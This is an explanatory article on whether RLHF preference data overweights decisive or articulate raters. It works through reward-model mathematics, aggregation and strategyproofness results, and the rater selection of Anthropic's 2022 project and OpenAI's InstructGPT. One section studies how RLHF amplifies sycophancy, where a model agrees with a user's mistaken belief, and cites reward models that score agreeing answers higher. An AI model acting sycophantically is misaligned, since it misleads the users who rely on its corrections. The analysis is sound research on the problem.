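# Do human feedback pipelines overweight the preferences of confident, articulate raters?

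## How a rater's judgment becomes part of a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its answers. A developer pays people, called raters, to compare answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

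Reinforcement learning from human feedback is now one of several stages of training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it alongside instruction fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. AI models also make many of the comparisons people used to make, though leading developers still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Human raters matter most where no program can judge the answer, as with tone, clarity or how much an answer should hedge.

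Far fewer people rate a model's outputs than use the model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) relied on about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose three-stage training method became standard. If some raters in so small a group have more influence than others, their preferences affect everyone who uses the model. The worry is that the extra influence goes to people who are decisive, pushy or good with words, whether or not they judge better.

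### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user asks whether to repot a houseplant in January. Answer A is "No. Wait until spring." Answer B is "Spring is usually better, but badly crowded roots can be a reason to repot now. What kind of plant is it?" A rater reads both and picks A.

Many interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie, which forces the rater to favor one answer. Most developers then discard the degree of preference and keep only a preference label, which records that A was preferred to B. In the InstructGPT project, a rater ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, the team had only one rater judge most comparisons, so nobody could outvote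 that rater. When several raters judge the same item, the developer needs an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote, to turn their labels into training data.

The labels go to the reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score, for any prompt and answer. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

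P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%.

Training compares that prediction with the rater's choice by computing a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all the labels. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, a gap of about 1 gives the lowest average loss.

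In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No rater looks at these answers. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for 33,000 prompts and ran the last stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A rater's judgment about a houseplant can therefore change an answer about a mortgage, if the reward model has learned from it to score short, flat answers above hedged ones. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same raters' choices between pairs of answers, a method called direct preference optimization.

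The formula has no term for the rater, even though labels come from particular people, some of whom give thousands. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption behind this omission, which is that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. If that were true, it would hardly matter who gave each label.

### Where one rater can gain on another

A rater's influence is how much the reward model's scores would change if that rater's labels were removed or altered. Retraining the model without each rater in turn would measure this, but it would take a great deal of computation. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a less demanding approximation, which estimates how a reward model would shift if training put slightly more weight on a single label. Adding up these estimates for all of one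 rater's labels would give a rough measure of that rater's influence.

Influence can become unequal at seven points, roughly in the order in which a label meets them:

- Recruitment decides who has any influence at all, and a screening test that rewards good writing lets in good writers.
- The standard loss counts labels, not people, so a rater who supplies 5,000 labels has about ten times the weight of one who supplies 500.
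- A developer may discard weak judgments, as Anthropic's researchers did in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) when they dropped every comparison that carried the faintest preference on the scale.
- A developer may add a margin to the loss, which demands a wider score gap for "much better" than for "slightly better".
- Reliability weighting gives more say to raters whom the developer judges accurate, often because they agree with the researchers or with one another.
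- Raters who talk over hard cases, as OpenAI's did in a shared chat room for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), can carry one person's opinion into several people's labels.
- Where a developer trains on written reasons as well as choices, a rater who writes full and clear ones supplies more material.

Discarding the faintest preferences and using margins can both give decisive raters more influence on the reward model. Suppose two raters each judge 1,000 pairs, and one uses the faintest mark 300 times while the other uses it 50 times. After those labels are discarded, the first rater has 700 left and the second has 950, or 36% more. Yet the two may have been equally sure of their judgments, and the first may simply use strong marks more sparingly. Anthropic's researchers gave every remaining label the same weight, so in that project a rater gained no further influence by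 choosing "much better" over a weaker mark that also survived the cut.

Good writers can gain influence through recruitment and written reasons, and assertive people can gain it in the chat room. The other routes don't favour either trait by themselves. Raters who work faster or longer gain influence by submitting more judgments, and a reliability filter can easily exclude an outspoken rater with unusual opinions.

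### Traits of raters and traits of answers

It is easy to run several different things together under the word "confident".

Confidence is how sure a rater says they are, while preference strength is how much better they say one answer is. A gardener may be certain that answer A is slightly better, while someone who has never kept a plant has a hunch that B is far better. Rating scales tend to blur the two. Anthropic's researchers described their scale as one of preference strength, while *Learning to summarize from human feedback* treats a similar scale as a measure of confidence. Because raters don't all mean the same thing by the same mark, that paper also sets a separate "high confidence" threshold for each rater, above which the researchers expected the rater's labels to match their own 80% of the time.

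Accuracy is how often a rater's choice matches an outside standard, such as a known fact or an expert's verdict, and many people are confident when they are wrong. Consistency means giving the same judgment when shown the same or an equivalent item again. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can be perfectly consistent while measuring something other than what the developer meant. They also draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A rater can therefore look decisive without having a preference, and an interface with no tie option will still collect a label from that rater.

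Assertiveness is a tendency to state views firmly and press them on others, so it requires other people. It differs from certainty, because a rater working alone may be quite certain without arguing with anyone, while a rater in a chat room may press a lightly held view until everyone else gives in.

Articulateness is skill in written expression, while verbosity is only length, so an articulate rater may explain a choice in one sentence. Neither guarantees accuracy. In *Cicero* (2018), a project in which crowdworkers argued over their answers, the researchers considered identifying good workers by the complexity of their written justifications. After they improved the training, they found no significant correlation between that measure and workers' initial accuracy on one of their tasks. The measure was a school-grade readability formula that rises with longer sentences and words, so it probably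 captured verbosity at least as much as skill.

All of these are traits of the rater, and they are separate from the tone of the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias" among the common errors in preference data. Its example is a fluent wrong answer that raters prefer, and it doesn't depend on how the raters themselves talk or feel. A diffident rater can like the flat "No. Wait until spring" because it sounds sure, while a very confident rater can insist on the hedged answer.

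The style of a model's answers is weak evidence about which raters had the most influence. If a reward model favours assured answers, assured raters may have dominated the labels, or every rater may have had the same mild preference for assurance and counted equally. Instructions to raters can also make a model's answers less assured. InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility.

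### What would count as too much

Deciding whether a rater has too much influence requires a standard, even when that influence is measured technically. Min and colleagues scored labels as helpful or harmful by their effect on a separate set of trusted comparisons, so the choice of that set determines which labels look bad. If the set favours concise answers, labels from raters who prefer long ones will be scored as harmful.

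Overweighting can be measured against at least three baselines. The first is equal influence for every rater, regardless of skill or how many labels they supply. Under an accuracy baseline, a rater's influence should rise with how often they are right. Under a population baseline, the combined weights should match the people who will use the model, so a group that makes up a fifth of users should have a fifth of the influence.

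Suppose three raters work on a project. One is assertive and has 50% of the total weight, and the other two have 25% each. On questions with known answers, the assertive rater is right 80% of the time and the others 65%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the assertive rater is 30 points better than chance and the others are each 15 points better. The assertive rater belongs to a group that makes up 20% of users, and the other two belong to the group that makes up the remaining 80%.

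On the houseplant question the assertive rater prefers A and the others prefer B. Treating each person's weight as a share of the labels on that pair, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the score gap that each baseline would produce:

| Baseline | Fair share for the assertive rater | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 33% | −0.69 |
| Accuracy above chance | 50% | 0 |
| Mirror of users | 20% | −1.39 |

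The assertive rater's actual share, 50%, matches the accuracy baseline, but it is 1.5 times the share under equal weighting and 2.5 times the share that the makeup of the users would justify. At 50%, the reward model scores the two answers equally, whereas under either of the other two baselines it would score B higher. The accuracy baseline also depends on the weighting rule. If weights were proportional to raw accuracy, which is 80 for the assertive rater and 65 for each of the others, the assertive rater's share would be only 38%.

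Which baseline to use depends on what raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. First, raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so accuracy means agreement with the designers, who are free to overrule them. Second, they may supply evidence, either about facts, which favours expertise, or about what a community thinks, which favours a representative pool. Third, they may have authority of their own, like a small legislature, because they are a random, representative sample of the public. In that role, majority rule is a natural starting point, and removing people for disagreeing makes no sense. Ouyang and colleagues also raised the possibility that raters from a minority group might deserve extra weight when a text disproportionately affects that group, which none of the three baselines allows for.

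Measuring raters' accuracy is also difficult in practice, because someone has to supply the right answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. When researchers disagree with each other this often, a rater who disagrees with them may have a different view rather than be wrong.

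Coyne advises splitting the task up and matching the role to the question: evidence for whether a medication dose is correct, community standards for what is offensive, and the designers' own preference for an excited or neutral tone. A single preference label does not allow this, because the rater who picked "No. Wait until spring" may have judged the gardening, the brevity or the lack of hedging. If this rater's labels get more weight because they know about plants, their taste in tone gets more weight too.

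## Mathematical analysis of whose judgments move the reward

Decisive raters can gain influence even when a developer counts every label equally and never asks how strong a preference is. A wavering rater's labels partly cancel each other out, so they have less total effect than the same number of labels that consistently favor one kind of answer.

### Forty decisive raters and sixty hesitant ones

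Suppose 100 raters each judge the same large number of pairs like the houseplant one, with a flat answer A and a hedged answer B. Forty of them are decisive and choose A 95% of the time. The other sixty are hesitant. They lean towards B and choose it 65% of the time, which means they still choose A 35% of the time. A's share of all the labels is

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.59

Training matches the predicted probability to that share, which requires a score gap of ln(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36 in A's favour. Yet most raters lean towards B. If each had cast a single vote for the side they lean towards, B would have won 60 to 40 and the gap would have been −0.41.

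A rater's effect on A's share is proportional to the distance between their own rate of choosing A and 50%. That distance is 45 percentage points for a decisive rater and 15 for a hesitant one, so it takes three hesitant raters to offset one decisive rater, and here there are only 1.5 hesitant raters for each decisive one. If the forty decisive raters had been as hesitant as the rest, choosing A 65% of the time, A's share would have been 47% and B would have scored higher by 0.12. A scores higher only when the forty choose it more than 72.5% of the time.

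This advantage is limited. With plain binary labels, each label counts once however sure the rater was, and a rater who always chooses A has a pull of 50 points, barely more than one who chooses A 95% of the time. Confidence alone adds nothing. A rater who is certain that the flat answer is better in one pair and equally certain that the hedged answer is better in the next affects the scoring of flat answers no more than someone tossing a coin.

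A decisive rater can affect the reward more by persuading a colleague than through their own judgments. If they persuade one hesitant rater to judge as they do, that rater's rate of choosing A rises from 35% to 95%. This 60-point increase is larger than the 45 points by which the decisive rater's own rate exceeds 50%.

The forty decisive raters prevail as a group only because they all lean the same way. If instead 40% of each group leaned towards A and 60% towards B, as firmly as before, A's share would be 44.6% and B would score higher by 0.22, in line with the head count. Each decisive rater would still have three times the influence of a hesitant one, but the decisive raters on one side would offset many of those on the other. Decisive raters therefore gain an advantage as a group only if decisiveness correlates with a particular view. Sometimes it may, since Ghafouri and colleagues found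 that inconsistent ratings were skewed in a particular direction in two datasets.

### Why consistent raters might deserve more weight

There is a good argument that the forty decisive raters should have even more influence. Suppose each question has a right answer, and decisive raters find it 95% of the time and hesitant ones 65%. The best way to combine independent verdicts is then to weight each by the log-odds that it is correct, which is 2.94 for a decisive rater and 0.62 for a hesitant one. A decisive rater's verdict should therefore count nearly five times as much as a hesitant rater's, but pooled training weights them equally. Some extensions of the Bradley-Terry model, such as the CrowdBT method described in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), estimate each rater's reliability and weight their labels accordingly.

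The argument assumes that consistent choices are accurate and that all the raters are trying to answer the same question. Without those assumptions, the extra weight can go to the wrong raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* models an inattentive rater as someone who judges some pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the others. Suppose the sixty always prefer B when they pay attention, but pay attention only 30% of the time. They will choose A on half of the remaining 70%, which gives the 35% in the example. If the forty always prefer A when they pay attention, and pay attention 90% of the time, they will choose A 95% of the time.

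The labels are the same as before, but now all the preferences behind them are firm, with sixty people wanting hedged answers and forty wanting flat ones. Giving the sixty less weight because their labels are noisy would make the result less representative. To recover what the whole group wants, a developer would have to give the sixty more weight to compensate for the share of their labels decided by coin toss. Discounting noisy raters works well when everybody shares one view and some people report it badly, but when the noisy raters hold a different view, it further reduces their influence on the result.

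### Dropping weak judgments and adding margins

In the original pool, hesitant raters supply 60 of every 100 labels. If the developer discards 40% of those 60 as too weak, regardless of which answer they favour, the pool loses 24 labels, 8.4 for A and 15.6 for B. The hesitant raters then supply 36 of the remaining 76 labels, a minority. A's share rises to 50.6 / 76, or about 67%, and the score gap nearly doubles, from 0.36 to 0.69.

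The gap grew because the people who used the weak mark also tended to prefer B, not because anyone discarded labels for supporting B. If the developer had thrown out 40% of everyone's labels, A's share would have stayed at 59%. In the version where both groups divide 40 to 60, discarding the same portion of hesitant labels moves the gap only from −0.22 to −0.25, towards the majority's choice. Anthropic's practice of dropping the faintest preferences could therefore have had a large effect or almost none, depending on who used that mark and what they preferred.

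Meta used a margin in training its Llama 2 models, which directly gives emphatic labels more influence. If g is the score of A minus the score of B, a margin of m changes the loss for a label that favours A from −ln σ(g) to −ln σ(g − m).

Now let one rater say that A is better, with margin m₁, and another say that B is better, with margin m₂. The total loss is

L(g) = −ln σ(g − m₁) − ln σ(−g − m₂)

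Its slope is σ(g + m₂) − σ(m₁ − g), which is zero when g + m₂ = m₁ − g. The loss is therefore smallest at

g = (m₁ − m₂) / 2

Suppose one rater prefers answer A and another prefers answer B. Without margins, their labels cancel and the answers score the same. But if the first rater marks A as "much better", with a margin of 1, and the second marks B as "slightly better", with a margin of 0, A scores 0.5 higher than B. The reward model then predicts that A would win 62% of the time because the first rater was more emphatic.

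The effect of a margin is also limited. When the scores are level, a label pushes on them with a force of σ(m), which is 0.5 with no margin and always stays below 1. One label with a margin, however large, therefore can't outweigh two opposing labels without one. At a margin of 1 the force is 0.73, about one and a half times that of a label with no margin, and this difference still matters over a large dataset. If the forty decisive raters' labels all had a margin of 1 and the other sixty raters' labels had none, the original score gap of 0.36 would grow to about 0.75, even if the developer discarded no labels.

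### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

The Bradley-Terry formula allows only a restricted kind of disagreement between raters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that one way to justify the formula is to assume that every answer has a true score, which each rater sees with a personal bias. The differences between these biases must then follow the same bell-shaped logistic distribution for every pair of answers. A population in which some raters hold firm preferences and others waver violates that assumption.

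In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed reward models trained on labels that depend on "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the model. Hidden context includes a rater's identity and the random lapses that make a rater inconsistent. They proved that training on pooled labels then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all possible answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score, with a small penalty to keep scores finite.

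With only two answers, this is the pooled share, but with three or more, the other answers also affect the score. Suppose the houseplant example also has an answer C, a long lecture on root systems, and five raters judge every pair. Three rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 80%. B averages 70%, so A gets the highest score.

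Now suppose the two dissenters rank A last, below the lecture (C). A then beats C only 60% of the time, and its average falls to 60%. B still averages 70% and takes first place, even though three of the five raters prefer A to both alternatives. Each label still counts only once, but a rater can lower an answer's average further by voting against it in more comparisons.

Borda counting depends on how many alternatives a rater places above or below an answer, not on how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. The majority would slightly rather not hear about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. Training on the pooled data lowers the score of answers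 that mention the grants because the majority wins more of the comparisons.

Some ethical views hold that this is a mistake and that stronger preferences should count for more. A utilitarian, for example, would add up how much each person gains or loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi in support of this approach. Under the theorem, if a society's choices under uncertainty obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and the society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of theirs.

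By this standard, the original pooled result may give decisive raters too little influence. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives each person their own Bradley-Terry model, so someone who cares more about a difference chooses more consistently. On that reading, the forty's choices imply a personal score gap of 2.94 in favour of A, and the sixty's imply a gap of 0.62 in favour of B. The average over all 100 people is 0.81 in favour of A, more than twice the pooled gap of 0.36. Each of the forty cares nearly five times as much as each of the sixty but has only three times the influence on the pooled result, because the logistic curve flattens as preferences grow stronger.

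Gölz and colleagues prove that some of this loss is unavoidable. They construct a population in which a small minority cares greatly about one answer and everyone else mildly prefers the others. They choose the group sizes so that every comparison splits evenly, which means the labels don't reveal which answer the minority cares about. Suppose people choose an answer they value fully over one they don't value at all 99.3% of the time. If each person supplies only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average satisfaction. Standard RLHF guarantees only about 16%, and the guarantee can be far lower when training must also keep the model close to its starting point.

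This analysis treats consistent choices as a sign of strong feeling, but some people choose consistently whether or not they feel strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to those with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

Real reward models depart from the assumptions behind the Borda result in two ways. First, Sun and colleagues point out that a given answer usually appears in only one comparison, so its score depends heavily on labels for similar answers. Second, a reward model can't give every answer its best-fitting score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proved that a simple linear reward model trained with this loss can rank answers against a consistent majority, and can even score one answer above another when every voter prefers the second.

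A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that a reward model can still contradict unanimous preferences when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network. In one of their constructions, two groups of voters disagree about every pair of answers except one, in which the two answers are almost identical. Training fits the many disputed comparisons as well as it can, and the resulting model ranks the pair everyone agrees on in the wrong order. Comparisons can affect the scores more when the answers are very different or when similar comparisons occur often, so a rater's influence depends partly on which pairs the developer assigns them.

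### What a rater can gain by exaggerating

The two dissenters in the Borda example have a reason to rank A last even if they prefer it to the lecture. In that case, A wins if they rank honestly, but their favourite, B, wins if they put A last. A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda counting has long been known not to be strategyproof.

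*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate a separate reward function for each rater and then combine them. Its example has two raters and two features, which could be brevity and warmth. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. One answer has half a unit of each feature, and the other has three quarters of a unit of brevity and no warmth.

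If both raters are honest, the first answer beats the brief one by 1 to 0.75 on their combined scores. But the first rater can pretend to dislike warmth as much as the second rater likes it. Their ratings of warmth then cancel, and the first answer's score falls to 0.5, so the brief answer wins. The first rater gains a quarter of a unit, and the second rater is worse off.

Their worst case is much more damaging. Ten of eleven raters want plain wording, and each cares about it with a strength of 1. One answer is very plain and would give them a combined satisfaction of 9.9. A second answer isn't plain at all, gives the eleventh rater a benefit of only 0.1, and rhymes, which no one cares about. The eleventh rater pretends to care about rhyme with a strength of 10, which is the most the method allows and equals the other ten raters' combined strength. The second answer then wins with a reported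 total of 9.95, and the real total falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved this for a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare. The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary pooled training, where one rater's influence is capped. The proofs also show what a determined rater could do, but don't establish that paid raters do it. The problem can arise even without deliberate manipulation, because these methods infer how much a rater cares from how consistently their choices follow a feature. A rater who sticks rigidly to a habit can therefore look like one with an intense preference.

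Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategyproof method, meaning one in which raters cannot gain by exaggerating or otherwise misreporting their preferences, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. With eleven raters, that is at most one eleventh. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which says that a strategyproof rule for choosing among three or more options must let one person dictate the result or rule out all but two options in advance.

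One proposed safeguard is to take the median of the raters' estimated weights on each feature. If ten raters value brevity at 1 and an eleventh claims to value it at 10, the average is 1.8 but the median is still 1. When a developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently, the gain from lying shrinks towards zero as each rater supplies more labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe another safeguard, in which the developer records only the direction of each person's preference on each question and then holds a vote. Exaggerating a preference then has no effect, but someone who honestly cares a great deal has no more say than someone who barely cares.

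### How optimisation enlarges a small tilt

A score gap of 0.36 is modest, since it corresponds to raters choosing A 59% of the time. But the language model trained on those scores may give flat answers nearly all the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this step for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Much of its mathematics applies to any trait of an answer.

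They start from the ideal solution to the last stage of RLHF. If the original model gives an answer y with probability π(y), the trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

π(y) × e^(β r(y))

where r(y) is the answer's score and β is the optimisation pressure. A high β means a weak penalty for moving away from the original model. The trained model shows more of a trait exactly when, among the original model's answers, the trait goes together with a high value of e^(β r).

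In the houseplant example, suppose that the original model gives flat and hedged answers equally often, and that all answers of the same kind get the same score. Training then multiplies the odds of a flat answer by e^(β × score gap). The table shows the resulting share of flat answers, first with all the labels and then after the developer discards 40% of the hesitant raters' labels.

| Optimisation pressure β | All labels (gap 0.36) | Weak labels discarded (gap 0.69) |
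|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 59% | 67% |
| 5 | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 97% | 99.9% |

At a pressure of 1, the model reproduces the split among the labels. At 10, hedged answers almost disappear, although 60 of the 100 raters lean towards them. The effect is smaller if the original model rarely gives flat answers. For example, at a pressure of 5 and a gap of 0.36, flat answers would rise from 1% of answers to only about 6%.

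Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern for best-of-N sampling, in which the model drafts N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If every flat answer scores higher than every hedged one, a hedged answer is chosen only when all N drafts are hedged. With four drafts, 94% of the final answers are flat. Even a tiny difference in score would have the same result. A group of decisive raters large enough to change which answer scores higher can therefore have a much greater effect on the model than its share of the labels would suggest.

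When scores vary within each kind of answer, near-unanimous judgments become especially important. Imagine one answer that agrees with a user's mistake and ten that correct it. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections by 60 to 40, but they prefer the tenth correction by 99 to 1. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all the labels, but its score is still below the average for the corrections. That average depends on log-odds, which are more than eleven times as large for a 99 to 1 preference as for a 60 to 40 one. One near-unanimous judgment can therefore outweigh several mild ones across many answers, even though the logistic curve limits how much a firm camp can add within a single pair.

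A bias in the ratings can be amplified only if it remains after the ratings are pooled. Raters' unrelated errors tend to cancel out, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can affect a model's behaviour when they push many raters' judgments in the same direction.

To see how common such tilts are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Increasing N in best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.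 The experiment tested only finished reward models, so it can't show whose labels produced the tilt.

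## Who supplies the feedback in real pipelines, and how much each person supplies

A small group of raters can change which answers a reward model scores highly if they share preferences and supply enough of the labels. In 2022 Anthropic relied on a small group of raters, and its researchers chose them largely for how well they wrote.

### How Anthropic picked its raters in 2022

The raters for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* chatted with a model about whatever they liked and picked the better of two replies at each turn. Anthropic's researchers conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge the replies better. Writing was easier to check than the choices between replies, so the team read samples of the raters' dialogues and didn't filter anyone by the quality of their choices.

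The team invited experienced US workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and then vetted only the most prolific, about 20 people who had together produced about 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, and kept working with the ones they liked. They vetted freelancers from the hiring site Upwork in a similar way, and the "select" group grew to around 30.

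When 20 people supply 80% of the data, each supplies 4% on average. Suppose another 100 people supplied the rest, at 0.2% each, so that one prolific rater counted as much as 20 of the others. If the 20 prolific raters chose flat answers 60% of the time and everyone else chose them 40% of the time, flat answers would get 56% of the labels. If each person had equal weight, flat answers would get only 43%.

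Anthropic's paper is good evidence that a developer selected raters for how well they wrote, and that a few people supplied most of the labels. It doesn't show that the good writers preferred different answers from other people, the way the twenty in this example do.

The team collected some evidence on its conjecture. Raters reviewed one another's conversations, and the researchers considered using each person's performance as a reviewer to estimate the quality of the conversations that person wrote. But good reviewers did not reliably write the conversations that impressed the researchers. The review scores were noisy because topics varied and the models kept changing, so I consider this only weak evidence against the conjecture.

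Keeping only the raters with high agreement scores would have excluded some of the people whom Anthropic's spot-checks favoured. Choosing between replies became harder as conversations grew more sophisticated, and raters who often raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores.

When the researchers compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 comparisons, the two sides agreed about 63% of the time, which the team called poor. Tossing coins would give 50%. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each side finds it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

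p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63

On these assumptions, each side is right about three quarters of the time (p ≈ 0.75, taking the solution above one half). The 63% figure can't show whether choosing good writers helped without a comparable figure for raters chosen some other way. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unusual, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

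How raters were paid also affected how much influence each had. About half of the select raters came from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, but the Mechanical Turk raters supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, or four to six times as many per person as the Upwork raters. Mechanical Turk raters were paid by the task, so they took on more work and hurried through it, while Upwork raters could be paid by the hour.

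The Upwork raters later gained another advantage, a tool for rewriting one of the model's replies. The team recorded the rewritten version as better than the original, so a rater who used the tool wrote the winning answer as well as choosing it. This is about as directly as articulateness can influence a preference dataset. The tool affected less than 10% of the 22,000 comparisons from the project's final phase.

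Anthropic's team discarded the weakest preferences, which gave decisive raters an advantage. But the instructions told raters to press a button near the middle of the scale if two replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. Raters who followed this advice carefully lost more labels than those who ignored it, so some of the raters who looked decisive may just have skimmed the instructions.

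In an anonymous survey, the select raters were only slightly more educated than the others. Of the 28 select raters, 20 (71%) had at least a college degree, compared with 64% of the 115 others, a gap of about two people in a group that size. Age differed more. None of the select raters was over 54, compared with 16% of the others.

### What InstructGPT's screening test rewarded

OpenAI tested its contractors before they produced any training data. Ouyang and colleagues scored candidates on four criteria:

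- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of answers
- how well they wrote their own answers to delicate prompts, on a scale of 1 to 7
- which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech

The team looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two and a writing score of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

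The writing test favoured articulate people, which served a practical purpose because the contractors also wrote example answers for the language model to imitate. The question about comfort favoured people willing to claim competence, and it was the closest either company's project came to selecting for confidence. OpenAI asked it because the company wanted a team that could cover many groups and couldn't legally hire by demographic category.

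The two agreement tests selected candidates whose judgments matched those of OpenAI's researchers. Even a fluent, self-assured candidate would have fallen below the threshold by ranking answers differently from the researchers a third of the time. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model was partly aligned to their own preferences.

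The team hired a second group from the same companies to find out whether the result suited anyone else, without screening them or using their labels for training. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the contractors who had trained the model. Screening evidently hadn't selected people with unusually uniform tastes, although the small gap might also reflect differences in the items each group judged.

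The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the older model it was built on, about as often as the training contractors did. In a separate test, the team divided its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the choices of the held-out raters 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on.

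These results are evidence against the idea that InstructGPT merely reflected the quirks of a few individuals, but they are much less informative about a narrow difference in taste. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so a person could prefer InstructGPT regardless of their views on hedging. The five-group test could also miss such a difference. Suppose 3% of comparisons depended on flat versus hedged wording, and the left-out group had the opposite taste, so the model's accuracy on those comparisons fell from 90% to 10%. Its overall accuracy would fall by only 2.4 points, less than the drop the team measured. And if screening had selected contractors who all shared some taste, leaving out a fifth of them wouldn't reveal it.

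InstructGPT's treatment of ties gave decisive contractors a small advantage. The interface encouraged contractors to mark answers of similar quality as tied, and the team dropped tied pairs before training, so contractors who marked fewer ties supplied more comparisons. Ranking more answers at once gave no such advantage. The training loss averages over the pairs within each ranking, so a ranking of nine answers counts about the same as a ranking of four.

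Many of OpenAI's prompts came from customers, and the team limited each customer's influence by accepting no more than 200 of their prompts. A developer could cap the labels from each rater in the same way.

### Paid raters in 2026

Paid comparisons have continued since those two projects. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it engages workers through data work platforms for tasks that include "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

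The card's section on these workers is two sentences long, and the second is about pay and working conditions. It omits the number of raters, how the platforms choose them and how much each one contributes. The 2022 paper covered all three at least roughly. The platforms may now make some of the choices that Anthropic's researchers once made by reading dialogues.

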